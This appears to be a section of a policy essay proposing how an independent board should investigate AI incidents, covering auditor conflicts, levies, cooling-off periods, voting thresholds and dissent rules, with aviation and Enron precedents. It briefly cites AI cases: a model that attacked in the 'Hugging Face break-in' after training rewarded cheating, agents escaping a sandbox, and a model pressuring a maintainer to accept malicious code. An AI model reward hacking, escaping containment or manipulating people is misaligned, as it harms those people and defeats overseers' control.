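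The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each mattered. The quality of a laboratory's safety culture also has no true value that a second team can measure, as pollution does. Still, an auditor could rerun an escape test reported by another auditor, and the rest of the scheme would be easy to copy. A public body would assign each developer an auditor from an approved list and pay the fee from a fund that all the developers paid into.

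Even a well-chosen auditor is the wrong person to investigate a major failure at a company it has audited. An auditor who approved the company's sandbox has a reason to conclude later that something else caused the failure. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, was an extreme case of this conflict of interest. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Audit records would be valuable evidence for someone investigating an AI failure, but the investigator should also be free to conclude that the audit itself contributed to the failure.

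### Experts with ties to the companies

Most people who could examine a frontier model closely have worked for a developer, hope to, or have friends who do. The British institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to help lead its research. The NTSB has also drawn members from industry, including Graham, who came from an aircraft manufacturer. An AI board that refused such people would avoid obvious conflicts of interest, but it would have to trust the developer's explanations because it lacked the expertise to check them.

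It makes more sense to bar former AI company employees from cases about their old company than to bar them from the job. Suppose a board employed 24 investigators, and 18 of them had come from six AI companies, three from each. A ban on industry experience would leave six investigators. If the board instead barred former employees only from cases about their old company, it would have 21 investigators for a case about any one of those companies.

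That rule would not remove every bias. A former OpenAI engineer may be harsh towards Anthropic out of old rivalry, or lenient because she expects to need a job there. Shares are a more direct problem, because an investigator who still holds them could lose a lot of money by writing an honest report. Federal law bars government employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, and it often lets them defer tax on investments they have to sell. A board outside government would need an equivalent rule.

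*Cooling-off periods* make people wait before moving between an investigator and the companies it investigates. After Enron, Congress required a one-year gap before someone from an audit team could take a top financial post at the client. For AI, the wait should be longer for people leaving the investigator than for people joining it. Recruits who had to spend two years away from a laboratory first would arrive badly out of date, but a two-year wait before joining a company they had investigated would remove much of the temptation to please it. Engineers who can earn far more elsewhere may not accept a job that limits where they can work next, unless the board pays them for part of the wait.

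### Where the money and the investigators should sit

An AI investigator may need more money than the size of its staff suggests. METR's review at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. At that pace, an eight-week investigation with 40 working days would use about $2.7 million, and five such investigations would cost more than $13 million. That is nearly the Chemical Safety Board's whole budget, and it doesn't include salaries. The pace would probably slow after the first weeks, but the investigator should still be able to pay for its own computing instead of accepting credits from the company under investigation.

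A *levy* is a compulsory charge on an industry. After Enron, Congress funded the board that oversees auditors through a levy on companies listed on the stock market. If each of the six AI companies paid a levy of $5 million a year, the investigator would have $30 million a year, and no company that disliked a finding could withhold its share. Fixing the fee formula in law would also leave companies little to bargain with. When a company negotiates its own fee, there is a real danger that it will expect favours in return, as critics of industry funding warn.

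A levy does not stop an investigator's own leaders from refusing the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded through the Federal Reserve so that it does not have to ask Congress for money every year. In February 2025 its acting director, chosen by the president, declined to take the next instalment. After the Slaughter decision, a president who can replace an AI board's members could appoint people who would do the same, unless the law made the payments automatic.

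Multi-year funding also has a mixed record. Congress used to approve money for public broadcasting two years ahead to keep it out of yearly political fights. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved, and the corporation that distributed the money closed down. Advance funding is still worth having because it carries an investigator through a budget dispute or a government shutdown, but it cannot protect the investigator from a majority in Congress that wants it gone.

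Some of these difficulties would disappear if the investigator were outside the federal government. A university could hire researchers quickly, protect them with tenure and publish without government approval. Carnegie Mellon University has hosted a centre for responding to computer security incidents since 1988. But universities take research grants from the government and donations from technology companies, and the administration froze billions of dollars in grants to universities in 2025. A university also cannot compel a developer to hand over anything. It would be much better suited to rerunning models and checking an official investigator's results than to leading the investigation.

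An international body would be harder for one president or one company to control. In 2014 Ukraine let the Netherlands lead the investigation into the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight 17, which had taken off from Amsterdam. The Dutch Safety Board produced a detailed technical account. A developer operating in many countries might also prefer one inquiry to several.

After the Chernobyl disaster, the Soviet government controlled what international investigators saw, even though it could not dismiss them. In 1986 an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency examined the accident, relied heavily on what Soviet experts told it, and mainly blamed the reactor's operators. In 1992, with better information, the group revised its account and gave much more weight to the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly increase the reactor's power when operators inserted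 them to shut it down.

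## Membership, voting and dissent

Congress would also have to decide who sits on an AI board and how many members must agree on a finding. It could recruit technical specialists, let party leaders choose the members as they did for the 9/11 Commission, or combine the two methods.

The NTSB combines party balance with expertise. Under the U.S. Code's *General organization*, no more than three of its five members may come from one party. The president must choose at least three for their professional standing and knowledge of fields such as accident reconstruction, safety engineering and human factors (the study of how people work with machines). The other two need no expertise. A former member, writing in Aviation Week, divides appointees into those with excellent transport credentials and those with excellent political connections. He says he first asks anyone who wants the job whether they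 are a Republican or a Democrat.

The party limit is weaker than it looks because it doesn't require a president to fill the seats his own party cannot hold. The law allows at most five members of one party on the board that governs the postal service. *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards* (Heckman and Wagner, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had submitted only Republican nominees by July. Expertise doesn't guarantee an uncontested appointment. Senator Maria Cantwell voted against John DeLeeuw's appointment to the NTSB, though she said her objection was not necessarily about his qualifications (AIN, 2026). She thought that replacing a dismissed member who was still suing to get his job back would damage public confidence in the board.

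The NTSB's bipartisan board passed a hard test in January 2026, when it had to explain the Washington mid-air collision, a case in which a federal agency was mainly at fault. One seat was vacant, and Thomas Chapman stood aside for reasons he explains in *An Unofficial Transcript of the Jan. 27, 2026 NTSB Board Meeting Presentations* (2026). One Democrat and two Republicans decided the case. They were Homendy, who opened the meeting with *Opening Remarks on the Investigaton into the Midair Collision* (2026), Michael Graham and Todd Inman.

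### Experts who disagree

Specialists may care less about party, but they can be just as divided. In December 1985 a chartered DC-8 crashed just after take-off from Gander, in Newfoundland, killing 248 American soldiers and eight crew. The Canadian Aviation Safety Board investigated for three years. Its *Aviation Occurrence Report* stated that the board was not there to apportion blame, so its members had less reason than a court to take sides. Five of the nine concluded that ice on the wings had probably made the aircraft stall. In *Dissenting Opinion*, the other four (Bobbia, Filotas and colleagues, 1988) found no ice and blamed an on-board fire and a massive loss of power, possibly after a bomb exploded.

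The two groups drew different conclusions from the same evidence. The flight recorder's altitude trace fluctuated near the end. The majority took this for the shaking of a stalling aircraft, while the dissenters said the trace had behaved similarly on earlier flights at high weights. One engine had been turning more slowly than the others. The majority could not tell whether it had lost power in the air or slowed after sucking in pieces of tree, but the dissenters thought the good condition of its inlet vanes ruled out the second explanation. Some of the dissenters' other reasoning was weaker; for example, they concluded that the crew had checked the wings for ice partly because colleagues described the crew as conscientious.

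Willard Estey, a retired Supreme Court judge, reviewed the Gander crash case in 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Canada Judge Rejects New Gander Crash Probe*, he found too little evidence for the majority's conclusion and almost none for the minority's. Fire had destroyed most of the physical evidence, and he saw no point in reopening the investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) reports that the transport minister said the country's confidence in air safety had been shaken and announced a new investigative board.

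American board members have also disagreed over how to rank causes that they all accept. In November 2001 American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York after the first officer's rudder movements overloaded and broke off the tail fin. The staff listed two contributing factors, first the airline's pilot training and then the sensitivity of the Airbus's rudder system. The vice chairman proposed reversing them, and the NTSB recorded that Carol Carmody and Richard Healing voted against this. In FlightGlobal's *Accident investigation needs an atmosphere of calm to be effective*, Carmody says she heard no reason for the change and that it played down the role of training. The order affected whether American Airlines or Airbus looked worse, and both companies had lobbied hard. The board's chairman said the lobbying had put a "cancer into the process", according to FlightGlobal's *Airbus and American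 Airlines' tactics 'delayed report'*.

AI researchers have deeper differences. Those who expect advanced AI to escape human control may see the Hugging Face break-in as an early example, while those who doubt it may see a badly designed test. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of podcast interviews with leading proponents and critics of AI, suggests that such disputes are mostly about causes and forecasts rather than morals. This is mildly encouraging because evidence can settle some questions about causes. But a board of only AI experts could split as the Canadian board did, even if none of them had party loyalties.

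### How many votes a finding should need

If a ten-member body has six members from one side and four from the other, a six-vote rule lets the larger side issue a report alone, as the Democratic appointees did in the financial crisis inquiry. Under a seven-vote rule, the larger side needs at least one vote from the other side. With five members on each side, a six-vote rule has the same effect.

The table shows the drawbacks of each rule. For illustration, we assume in the last column that everyone on the first side supports the draft and that each member of the other side independently has a 30% chance of agreeing.

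| Seats | Votes needed | Minimum from the other side | Members needed to block | Chance of a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 6–4 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 76% |
| 5–5 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| 5–5 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 16% |
| 5–5 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.2% |

Under the seven-vote rule, for example, the chance that all four opponents refuse is 0.7 to the fourth power, or 24%. Requiring one vote from the other side is fairly easy to meet, but requiring three usually produces deadlock. Real members influence one another, however. If the other side always voted as a block, the chance of a report would be 30% under every rule except the first. The 9/11 commissioners reached unanimity because they had strong reasons to move together towards agreement, and a voting rule cannot create such reasons.

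The Federal Election Commission shows how membership and voting rules can lead to deadlock. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and it needs four votes to pursue a case. Its members have often split three to three, which leaves the case unresolved.

The other drawback is vague wording. A member with the deciding vote can ask colleagues to replace "OpenAI resumed testing two days after taking the compromised software offline" with "monitoring could have been stronger". All the members can sign the second version, but it is too vague to be of much use.

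Bargaining can also improve a report. In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The NTSB, which then had three members, considered recommending that airlines be required to collect and analyse flight data. Christopher Hart, the vice chairman, opposed this because airlines might lose the legal protection for data they shared with the FAA. His colleagues agreed that airlines should not have to share the data until Congress protected it, and he voted for the recommendation. The NTSB printed Hart's public statement with the report. In it he described the change and explained that he preferred the compromise to seeing the original version pass over his dissent.

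An AI board should vote on each cause separately, so that an objection to one does not block the others. Voting this way can produce an incoherent report, however. Suppose three members must decide whether training contributed to an attack, and all agree that it did only if training rewarded cheating and the habit carried over to the test. Ann believes both. Ben believes only that training rewarded cheating, and Cara believes only that such habits carry over. Each premise passes by two votes to one, but the conclusion fails by the same margin. The members would need to find such contradictions in the draft and resolve them before a final vote.

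If no explanation wins enough votes, the board should publish the facts, the rival explanations and the number of members who support each. This would prevent a minority from suppressing a report by refusing to vote for it. Members would have less reason to compromise if they knew the board would publish their version anyway, but a divided report is better than no report.

Members also need a private setting where they can change their minds. The U.S. Code lets a majority of the NTSB's members meet in private if they take no vote, the general counsel attends and, where applicable, at least one member from each political party is present. The board must later publish a summary. An AI board could copy this rule and keep its votes public.

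### Agreeing on the facts first

After a two-day public hearing in May 2026 on the crash of a UPS cargo plane, the NTSB (2026) said it would now move into "analysis mode". An AI board could add a formal step between the hearing and the analysis, in which members vote on a single factual record before anyone drafts an explanation. If they could not agree on an entry, they would mark it as disputed and print the evidence on each side, so nobody could hold up the whole record.

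The entries should describe what investigators observed and leave interpretation for later. At Gander, investigators following this rule would have written "the altitude trace fluctuated" rather than "the aircraft was stalling." The distinction is not always this clear, because people choose which facts to record with a theory in mind. Every member should therefore be able to add relevant evidence, even if the staff thought it unimportant.

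The Colgan Air investigation shows how useful a shared record can be. In *Colgan Findings* (2022), the NTSB says that fatigue had probably impaired the pilots, but that nobody could conclusively determine how much it had contributed. Deborah Hersman, the board's chairman, proposed listing fatigue as a contributing factor and lost two to one. She still voted for the report, and attached a statement that argued from the public evidence. The captain had spent the night in the company's crew room and logged in to a computer there at 3.10 a.m. He had been awake for at least 15 hours by the time of the crash. The first officer had slept no more than eight and a half hours in the previous 34, partly on overnight flights.

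Robert Sumwalt, whose view prevailed, replied that the crew's tiredness did not prove that fatigue had affected their performance, according to AVweb's *NTSB Concludes Pilot's Actions Caused Colgan Crash*. That is true, but Hersman pointed out that the board had listed the pilots' casual conversation as a contributing factor without measuring its effect either, and that earlier boards had cited fatigue on similar evidence. Her argument seems stronger, because the board should apply the same standard of proof to fatigue and conversation. Readers can see that she and Sumwalt disagreed about that standard, not about how long the pilots had slept.

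Hersman did not say what would have changed her mind. She might have accepted, for example, that fatigue was unimportant if rested crews had made the same mistakes just as often in a simulator. An AI board should require this of every dissent, along with three other things:

1. Use the shared record, or add new evidence to it in time for the majority to reply.
2. Answer the strongest evidence for the majority's explanation.
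3. Put the disagreement as a factual question to which the two sides give incompatible answers.
4. Say what result would change the author's mind.

The majority should have to meet the same conditions. Dissenters should get the same deadline and staff help as the majority, and their statements should appear in every edition of the report without a special page limit.

The third condition resembles instructions in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), which asks language models to find the points on which forecasters would disagree. The model must state each point as a neutral factual question, with two directly contradictory premises. In the Hugging Face case, members might ask whether the main model would attack as often if OpenAI repeated the last stage of its training without rewarding cheating. One member might expect little change and another a fall of at least half in the rate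 of attacks.

They could then design the experiment together and agree, before anyone sees the data, on what counts as an attack, how many times to run the test and what result would count against each of them. Psychologists call this *adversarial collaboration*. For example, Daniel Kahneman found that people's day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000 a year, while Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. They then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as a referee, and reported in 2023 that happiness levelled off only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people.

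Adversarial collaboration on AI risk has been less successful. *Why They Disagree* describes an earlier attempt in which small groups of experts did months of structured work but converged little. In an exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, the worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much. One of the best near-term tests they found would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap.

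An investigator has an easier job than those forecasters, because an investigator can often test an explanation within days by doing reruns, whereas nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then. Two members could agree that rewards for cheating contributed to the break-in, which is the only agreement the report requires, and still disagree completely about whether AI will one day escape human control.

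### Who should sit on an AI board

A board of seven full-time members would be large enough to cover the necessary skills. No party should hold more than four seats, and findings about causes should need five votes, so that no party could adopt a finding alone. If a president left two seats empty, any single member could block a finding, and the board might have to publish rival explanations more often.

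| Seat | What the member would examine | Best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (two seats) | Whether training or the test produced the behaviour | The two may belong to rival schools and disagree about every case |
| Security | How the agents got out and what could have stopped them | A security specialist may blame the sandbox for everything |
| Human factors | Why staff missed or discounted an alarm | Methods from cockpits may not suit an AI laboratory |
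| Organisational safety | How managers, budgets and deadlines shaped the decisions | Almost any company looks careless in hindsight |
| Law | Whether the evidence supports the wording and is fair to the people it names | A lawyer on the staff could do this without a vote |
| Affected public | Which harms and warnings the insiders overlooked | One person cannot represent everyone whom an agent might harm |

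The two machine-learning members should be people who have published different views about loss of control. This might encourage them to act as advocates for their schools of thought, but it would be worse if both came from the same school, because the other five members would often rely on them for technical judgements and might never hear the alternative.

The public member could be a volunteer who maintains free software, like the person Anthropic's model pressed to accept malicious code. The local resident on the Kemeny commission had a similar role. The board should not choose anyone who is suing a developer.

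The most contested question is whether current employees of AI companies should be members. They know the newest models better than anyone, and the industry might accept the findings more readily if they took part. The best objection is that they would have an interest in nearly every case, even if they stood aside when their own employer was under investigation. A finding that OpenAI should have stopped after the first alarm would set a standard for Anthropic and Google too, and a competitor's employee could gain from a harsh report. The lobbying over flight 587 shows how much companies can care about the order in which a report lists two factors.

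They should therefore supply experts and correct factual errors, as parties do in an air crash investigation, but should not vote. American aviation law already makes a similar distinction. When an accident raises a substantial question of public safety, the NTSB can set up a special board of one NTSB member and two members of the public. The public members must have relevant training and experience, and may not have a financial interest in any aviation business involved in the accident.

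Critics of the industry are also good at finding what a company has left out. The best objection to giving them a seat on the board is that someone who has spent years warning about reckless laboratories may find it embarrassing to conclude that a laboratory behaved reasonably. The company could then use the critic's past statements to dismiss the whole report. But a scientist known for calling the dangers exaggerated has a reputation to protect too, and a board that excluded everyone with a public opinion on AI would lose many of the people who know most about it.

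A narrower rule would be fairer. Members should stand aside from a case if they have already said publicly what caused the failure, but general criticism or praise of the industry should not disqualify them. Excluded members could still send the board written arguments, and the board should have to answer those that rely on evidence in the record.
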